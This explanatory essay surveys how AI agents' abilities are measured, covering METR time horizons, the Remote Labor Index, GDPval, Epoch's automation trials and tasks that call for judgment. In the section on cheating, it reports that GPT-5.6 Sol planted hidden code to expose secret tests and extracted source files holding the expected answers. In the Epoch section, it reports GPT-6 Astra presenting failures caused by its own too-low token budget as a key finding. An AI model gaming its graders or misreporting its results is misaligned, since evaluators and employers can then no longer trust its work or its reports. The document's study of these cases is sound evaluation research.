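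By then, the suite was running out of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer tasks, since most of those used for the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, with an upper limit more than twelve times the lower one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the figure of 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was very little data on where such an agent's success rate would fall below half.

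In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. They used a new suite, which METR published on 20 November 2026 and which extended the range to tasks of 200 hours, or five working weeks. On this suite, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be around 24 hours, and had given a one-in-five chance of anything above about 40. The comparison is loose because the suite is new, but progress was clearly towards the fast end of what Cotra had thought likely.

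A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold in a year, though the interval allows for growth of about fivefold to fiftyfold. The central estimate falls between the two that METR had published in January, 131 days (4.3 months) and 89 days (2.9 months). The November result therefore supports the view that growth has been faster than in 2019–2025, but it isn't evidence that growth has sped up again since the start of 2026. If the trend continues, the best agents' horizon will match the longest tasks in the new suite in about eight months, and METR's measurements will presumably become unreliable before then.

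### Whether the human times are right

The method depends on how long tasks take humans, and for long tasks most of these times are estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. One reason, according to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is that the human testers in the original study had to stop after eight hours. Timing people also takes a lot of work, and a reply to a question for METR's Thomas Kwa, in the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, says that METR's staff spent several researcher-years on a set of timings that is still incomplete. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates.

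In March 2026, METR checked its estimates of task length against measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. Individual human attempts were only somewhat better, with about 80% within a factor of three. When data are this noisy, the tasks with the longest listed times are probably ones that someone overestimated, which makes the best agents look better than they are. METR's rough correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though it couldn't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10–15%, so a few wildly inflated estimates can't explain them.

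METR's method also has a bias in the other direction. It averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer or would never have finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, included the failed attempts and found that this raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

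These errors matter a lot for the claim that an agent has a 12-hour horizon, but much less for the trend. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor-of-two error shifts the date at which agents reach a given level by only 3.6 months.

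The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, their times would be shorter than an average professional's, so the measured horizons of the newest agents would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. If researchers overestimate the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the true doubling time would be longer. ErnestScribbler couldn't test the first possibility without more data from METR, and the second is hard to exclude because most of the longest times in the suite are estimates.

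METR's testers are also new to each task. An engineer who has worked on a program for two years might fix a bug in twenty minutes that would take an outsider half a day. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for someone who does similar work every day. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. So an agent with a 40-hour horizon can do roughly what a capable newcomer could do in a first week, when most firms don't expect much.

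### How much depends on the statistics

METR's March analysis also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the same month, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had really failed, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. An agent can therefore get a longer 50% horizon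 by making careless mistakes on easy tasks, which is a defect in the method.

A handful of tasks can make a similar difference. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did extremely well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation and the suite being small.

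METR replies that nearly every reasonable statistical choice gives a result inside the intervals it had already published. This is true, and it is a fair defence of the intervals, but a weaker defence of the chart, because people remember the point estimates. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any statistical choice.

Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting.

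This is a case of Lewis's complaint that equal steps on AI scales needn't be equal steps in capability. Horizons grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so much of that growth took place in the easy stretch. The later growth, from one hour to several, didn't have that advantage, which may count against sceptics of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

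### Cheating and cost

An agent can also pass a task without doing it. METR calls it cheating when an agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

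METR concluded that its result for Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. 新智元 gives the figures as 11.3 hours or 270 hours, with confidence limits from 5 to 11,400 hours. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

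Neither way of counting is obviously correct. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure denies the agent credit for a task it could have done honestly, while counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. An employer would probably prefer the stricter rule, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. METR adds that the wording of the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate doesn't depend only on the model. The episode is a problem for the whole approach because running over a thousand attempts on a suite depends on automatic scoring, and Sol attacked the automatic scorer.

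Another complaint is that the horizon doesn't account for cost. Two agents that succeed equally often get the same horizon even if one spends a hundred times as much on computing, so some of the growth in horizons could come from spending more on each attempt. The AXRP interview discusses this possibility. A tight budget, on the other hand, could make a strong agent's horizon too short, because the long tasks that determine it require more steps and therefore cost more to run. METR guards against this by checking whether each model had enough budget. The horizon therefore measures what an agent can do when cost is not a major obstacle, rather than whether using it is cheaper than hiring someone.

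### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, contain everything needed to complete them, and end in a result that a program can check. Most jobs are less tidy, which METR gives as one reason why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite. Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to maintain it. In later work, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

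Longer tasks probably make this worse. A one-hour puzzle can easily be self-contained, but according to the reply in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't, because it involves other people, existing systems or decisions that no one has made yet. A designer who wants a self-contained 200-hour task has to leave most of that out, so the longest tasks may be the least typical of real work of the same length.

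*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents 80% horizons calculated from data that OpenAI and Google released on how often their models succeed at tasks their own employees give them. Faisal gives these horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

The ratios are less reliable than they look. The benchmark figures are Naam's extrapolations from the models' ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements of the same models. Some of the tasks employees give agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR designs its tasks so that a competent person can finish them. Employees' requests may also assume much that the agent has no way of knowing. But these objections can't easily account for a factor of 30, and OpenAI reported the same week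 that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on those in METR's original suite. The direction of Naam's result therefore seems right, though its exact size is uncertain.

METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but with very different horizons. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours in software and one a hundred times shorter in another field, it can do 24-minute tasks in that field half the time. The shorter horizon would take two years to reach 40 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and nearly four years at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

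The rate of growth outside programming and mathematics matters more than the present gap, and it is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects. Programs can check answers in both, so developers can use reinforcement learning, a training method that has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that this method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up similarly.

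METR's chart can't settle this, because it contains hardly any tasks of that kind. The November update included a few that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and the agents did worse on them than on coding, but there were too few to fit a trend. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Measuring a time horizon requires a clear pass or fail on every attempt, and for most paid work a person has to decide whether a client would accept what the agent produced.

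## Completing whole pieces of paid work

Test answers are usually compared with something the designer settled in advance, such as a number or the output of a program. A client who commissions a piece of work either accepts it or sends it back, and may reject it for a single fault even if the rest is good. Some of the client's requirements aren't in the brief because both sides take them for granted. For example, few people who order a floor plan would specify that the walls should match the sketch they supplied.

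An agent can meet most of the written requirements and still produce work that nobody would pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Remote Labor Index* when they tried to score freelance projects with detailed checklists. Design work in particular could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they had people judge each piece of work as a whole instead.

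### Freelance projects and the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. Together the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

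Most of the projects came from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work, along with its brief and input files. An agent gets the same brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the agent's work is judged acceptable.

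Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. But almost every deliverable failed, and two people who each passed a random 3% of them would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how consistently people would judge borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

At launch, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in total, about 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so none of them was a large commission.

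The researchers categorized the faults evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
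| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Many of these faults had little to do with professional skill, since anyone who opened an empty file or played the eight-second video would have noticed the problem. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. In one, an agent made sound effects for a retro video game.

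### From 2.5% to about 16%

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The previous best was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* later that month. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so they are a better record of mid-2026 than of the best agents in December.

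Some reports give the Fable 5 result as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this earlier figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The difference between these figures is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 240 projects. The leaderboard has no error ranges, but a standard calculation for 38 successes out of 240 gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%, still well above the 2.5% at launch.

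The agents in July also had a much better setup. At launch, agents had one hour and $30 per project, and their computers came with little of the relevant software. In July they had up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. They also had more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

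Better models probably still account for a good part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the researchers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, and the two shared a scaffold. Running one of the launch models in the July setup would give a clearer answer.

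The July examples also suggest that the faults have become harder to see. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures. A client looking only at the picture might have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety says that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displays would pass as finished work.

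A client may not get 16% of these projects done cheaply, because they also pay for the agent's failed attempts. If an agent spent the full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average price of the human work. Actual spending was lower, because the researchers set the budget high enough that most attempts wouldn't reach it. But a client also has to check which deliverables are good. The researchers' measure of savings counts only the cost of successful attempts. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the agent could avoid much of this waste, for example by giving it sound editing and giving the ring designs to a professional.

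An ordinary professional wouldn't score 100% on this benchmark either. The original professional's work passes by definition because it is the standard for comparison, and freelancers presumably choose good samples to sell. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes produce something worse, and evaluators would fail it. The paper has no score for a second freelancer, so the gap between Fable 5 and an ordinary professional is smaller than 84 percentage points by an unknown amount.

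### Why people still do the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the researchers built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. They adjusted it until its pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On the newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33%.

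The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help show which of two agents is better, but not how often a client would be satisfied. The researchers attribute its errors to the same weakness that holds back the agents it judges, since checking a 3D model means opening it in the right program and turning it around. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would fool any judge that didn't do this.

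The July results also limit how far one can extend the idea of a time horizon. METR's method assumes that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but on the RLI, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The agents couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which is quick work for someone with the right skill, yet they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours. Longer projects might still be harder within each field, with differences between fields hiding the pattern, but a few dozen successes are too few to check this. Across the whole set, how long a project takes a professional doesn't help much in predicting whether an agent can do it.

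### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

A freelance project arrives with everything the worker needs, whereas employees have to find much of it themselves. Epoch AI tried to include this part of the work by testing agents on tasks that its own staff do. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *How close is AI to taking my job?*, researcher Anson Ho proposed regularly testing agents on tasks from an actual job. The agents Ho tested failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

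In October 2026, the Epoch Automation Reports extended the idea to 11 tasks and six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have. It attempted each task once, without human help.

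Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on rubrics listing what Epoch would require of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. If an employee had submitted any of the agents' deliverables, Epoch would have rejected it or required revisions. In November, Hong tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee.

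The agents did best at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear about what to produce. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with so much information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The open-weight models had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

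GPT-6 Astra tested several other models in a pilot experiment, a small trial meant to show whether a larger study is worthwhile. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who trusted the report would have planned the larger study around a result caused by the low token budget.

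Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 can now do this acceptably on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated it in its daily work. The model met an employee's standard and the employer changed how it works, which is better evidence than any benchmark score. But if Epoch had kept the task and counted every task equally, the average would have been about three points higher, and an agent would have done acceptable work on one task out of 12 instead of none out of 11. As with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, the tasks that models have outgrown deserve as much attention as the latest score.

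### Partial credit and acceptable work

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. One reason is that the items differ in difficulty. For instance, agents suggested promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. If each counts as one item, an agent that can do only the first gets half the marks even though it has done much less than half the work.

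The value of a flawed draft also depends on what it costs to put right. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. An agent's draft meets some of the requirements, which account for a share *s* of those ten hours, and a person needs *c* hours to check the draft before doing the rest. The draft then saves

hours saved = 10*s* − *c*

If the draft completes 65% of a ten-hour job (*s* = 0.65) and checking it takes three hours, it saves three and a half hours. If the agent has met 65% of the items but these are the easy ones and make up only 30% of the work, the draft saves nothing. If checking took any longer, the employee would have done better to start from scratch.

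This calculation assumes that the person finds every mistake and that each mistake affects only its own part of the work. Astra's pilot experiment shows what happens when these assumptions fail. A marker could reasonably give such a report 80% for its working code, tidy charts and clear writing, but the report wouldn't be useful, because its main conclusion is wrong and the good parts make that conclusion easier to believe.

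An agent can also score well on the separate items of a task but rarely complete the whole task, just as it can succeed at single tasks but rarely complete a long project. This can happen, for example, when a task has ten essential items and the agent's chances of meeting them are independent.

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 93% | 48% |
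| 99% | 90% |

Failures tend to occur together, so an agent that meets 65% of the criteria will usually complete more whole tasks than it would if failures were independent. The gap between the share of criteria met and the share of tasks completed can still be very large. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has projects that would take weeks of office work and come with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

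The table is also a reason to expect sudden changes. An agent that improves from 65% to 80% on each item will still fail most tasks, and an employer may see little benefit. A further improvement of about the same size would let it complete most of them. Hong and colleagues similarly think AI's effects on the economy will grow as more tasks reach the point where nobody has to repair the result. A low rate of acceptable work now is therefore poor evidence that the rate will stay low.

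All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite fault, because it gives a near miss the same score as an empty file. A logo that needs ten minutes of a designer's time counts as a failure on the RLI, though the designer may have saved a day. Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators compare agents with one another, to detect progress before any client would accept the work. The automation rate measures only how often a client could do without the professional altogether.

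Rubrics can be too strict as well. Managers often return employees' first drafts with comments, without concluding that the employees can't do the job. An agent given one attempt and no feedback has no chance to revise. A fairer comparison would allow a round of revision and count the manager's time. Revision would probably raise the agents' scores, and would also test whether they can use criticism without introducing new mistakes.

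### Why the same model can score 71% or 2.5%

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation that follows certain World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take experts seven hours on average.

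Experts preferred GPT-5.2's work to a human expert's, or called it a tie, on 71% of GDPval tasks. GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the RLI, although it had less time to reason there. The two benchmarks cover very different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing and produce documents and spreadsheets, whereas most RLI tasks produce images, video, audio or 3D models. The judges and the amount of context can't easily explain such a large difference in scores, because in both benchmarks people compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the instructions and files contain nearly everything the agent needs.

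The two scores also mean different things at human level. If two equally good experts did the same tasks and tied on 14% of them, each would win 43%, and so would win or tie on 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro led GDPval in February 2026 with 60% wins and 14% ties, a total of 74%, so it was already better than the experts on these tasks, as far as the judges could tell. Brand and Burnham caution that little is known about how the judges chose, and some may have preferred work that only looked better.

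Brand and Burnham compare both with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its designers put the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, including duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. They also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the tasks may not be typical of work in those professions.

| Benchmark | Work | Information supplied | How the work is judged | Best result |
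|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Only what the project needs | People compare it with a professional's version | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Only what the task needs | Experts compare it with an expert's version | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Far more than the task needs | An AI model applies a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
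| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | Thousands of scattered messages and files | A rubric | All criteria met on 3% of tasks (2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | About what a new employee would have | A rubric for employees' work | 65% of items met (October 2026) |

The length of the work explains little of this. The APEX-Agents tasks take experts about two hours, much less than the tasks in GDPval, yet models did far worse on them. Two likely reasons are that models had to find the relevant material and that the tasks were deliberately revised, but the results don't separate these effects. The scoring rules matter at least as much. A model may be equally good at two tests even if it meets 65% of the items in one and meets all of the items on just 3% of tasks in the other.

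Agents' Last Exam, from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing, according to The College Fix. The Berkeley researchers found that agents could complete "a meaningful fraction of professional tasks", but every agent they tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest level, where tasks need deep knowledge of a field and reliable work over a long period. The average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks, and including more of the hardest ones would lower it without any change in the agents.

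Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a benchmark in November 2026 with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and finance. The best model scored 12% at launch, according to Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*. They expect most of the early revenue from AI to come from fields where very capable models are worth their high price, so they leave out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake for GDPval and Agents' Last Exam to choose fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. That view is reasonable for predicting revenue, but a test of human-level general competence that leaves out ordinary office work misses much of what the term is supposed to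 cover.

### Too tidy, or too much design work

Brand and Burnham think that even very high scores on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI could automate a whole job. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. It does not have to show drafts to a client, follow company policy or adapt to a change of plan. The designers also removed private information from the files, which may have made them simpler than real ones. If agents mastered all three benchmarks, Brand and Burnham would expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as programmers have already begun to do.

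The RLI is more open to this objection than its origin in real commissions suggests. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), work that depends on a team (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). They acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work. However, freelancers often work from a written brief with little background, so the tidy format is less artificial for them than for an employee.

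A different objection is that the RLI makes agents look worse than they are. It includes only projects whose results evaluators could see or hear in a web viewer. This excluded most back-end programming, the part of software that users never see, and left a lot of design and multimedia work, which models are much weaker at than text. The agents also had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop and Fusion 360, which many professionals use for images and 3D design, because those programs don't run on the agents' Linux computers. In some of the early tests, the agents relied on a separate model to generate video, and its difficulty with on-screen text counted against them.

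These objections can both be right, because the first is about what a high score would prove and the second is about what a low score proves. An agent that fails at ring design may still write excellent self-contained insurance reports, yet be unable to run a claims department. The RLI's 15.8% therefore can't be read as the share of remote jobs, or even of remote work, that AI could take over. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, marks it "Not enough info". Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the 240 projects, because the researchers keep the rest private so that models can't train on them.

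The amount of design work probably explains much of the difference between agents' results on the RLI and GDPval, but it can't be the main reason agents fall short of employees. AA-Briefcase consists of office work, and the best model fully completed 3% of it. Most of Epoch's tasks involve research, data or code, and the agents still failed to meet the standard. Both sets of tasks required agents to find the relevant information, decide what mattered and produce a coherent result, with little of the graphical work that hurts them on the RLI.

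Trouble with graphical software may also be the easier problem to fix. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on operating a computer through its screen, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A program can often check whether an agent has clicked through a form correctly, which makes such work suitable for reinforcement learning. Writing a program to detect that Astra's key finding came from its own token limit is much harder.

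## Judgment, learning and noticing one's own mistakes

The same few abilities recur in explanations of why agents fall short of employees. Judgment is the ability to choose well when feedback is slow or unclear. A magazine editor who picks a cover story, for example, may never find out whether another would have sold better. Lasting learning means carrying a lesson from one task to the next, so that an editor who hears once that readers hated a certain kind of cover doesn't run another. Noticing one's own mistakes means, for example, rereading a headline and seeing that it is misleading before anyone complains.

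People can have one of these abilities without the others. An editor with excellent taste, for example, may never reread anything. The distinction matters for agents because the remedies differ. Better notes could help an agent that forgets, but not one that can't tell a good cover from a bad one. The abilities also depend on one another, since an agent can't learn from a mistake it doesn't notice. GPT-6 Astra mistook the effect of its own token limit for a finding about other models, so it could hardly have made a note to avoid that error next time.

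### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November update are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. According to Faisal, the evaluation-design task required models to produce evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR staff scored the designs. Feedback on this kind of work is slow because an evaluation can seem sensible at first and turn out months later to have a loophole or to measure something nobody needs to know.

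The staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is probably lower than the standard for using a design. METR would have little reason to use a design that only just meets a minimum standard if its own staff can write better ones.

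How much the zero means depends on how often people's designs would succeed. If METR uses one in ten of the evaluations its researchers propose, ten designs from equally good agents would all fail 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The change over the year is probably more informative, though two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), one of five tasks that METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA as covering questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which arguments can still make progress. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the correct moral theory,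 but its supporters and opponents often agree that a particular objection is serious. People therefore rated the arguments in the dataset instead of the conclusions.

Each item pairs a text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how much damage it does, and whether it is correct. They also give an overall rating. According to Epoch AI, there are now 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model rates the same critiques, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

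One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave this critique 0.9 overall, while three experts gave it between 0 and 0.05. The first premise does contain the word, but it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are true too. A critique that made this point got between 0.95 and 1 from the experts.

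Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

The human standard on LMCA comes from a handful of people. In the version that Cooper and colleagues describe, Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. They also warn that a model could score well by picking up on style, since the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. This shortcut would inflate models' scores, so it can't explain why models still do worse than people.

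Agents also show weak judgment outside philosophy. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model succeeded on some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take a person weeks. However, agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do.

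### Finding faults without being told

Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 in November illustrate the difference between fixing a fault and finding it. In 1941, the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable to recreate the course in a fun and engaging form that would teach people about poetry. Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works, and had other agents criticise every word and check the claims against the sources. Mollick also checked the site, partly with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

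But the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, accurate but joyless. Mollick complained and asked for something beautiful, and Fable made a childish game in which the visitor had to ring bells. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable needed only minutes to fix each problem, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

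Mollick wonders whether this is a difference in taste, the result of incomplete instructions, or a weakness in the AI. Incomplete instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the original request asked for something fun. The quick repairs show that Fable could produce the better version.

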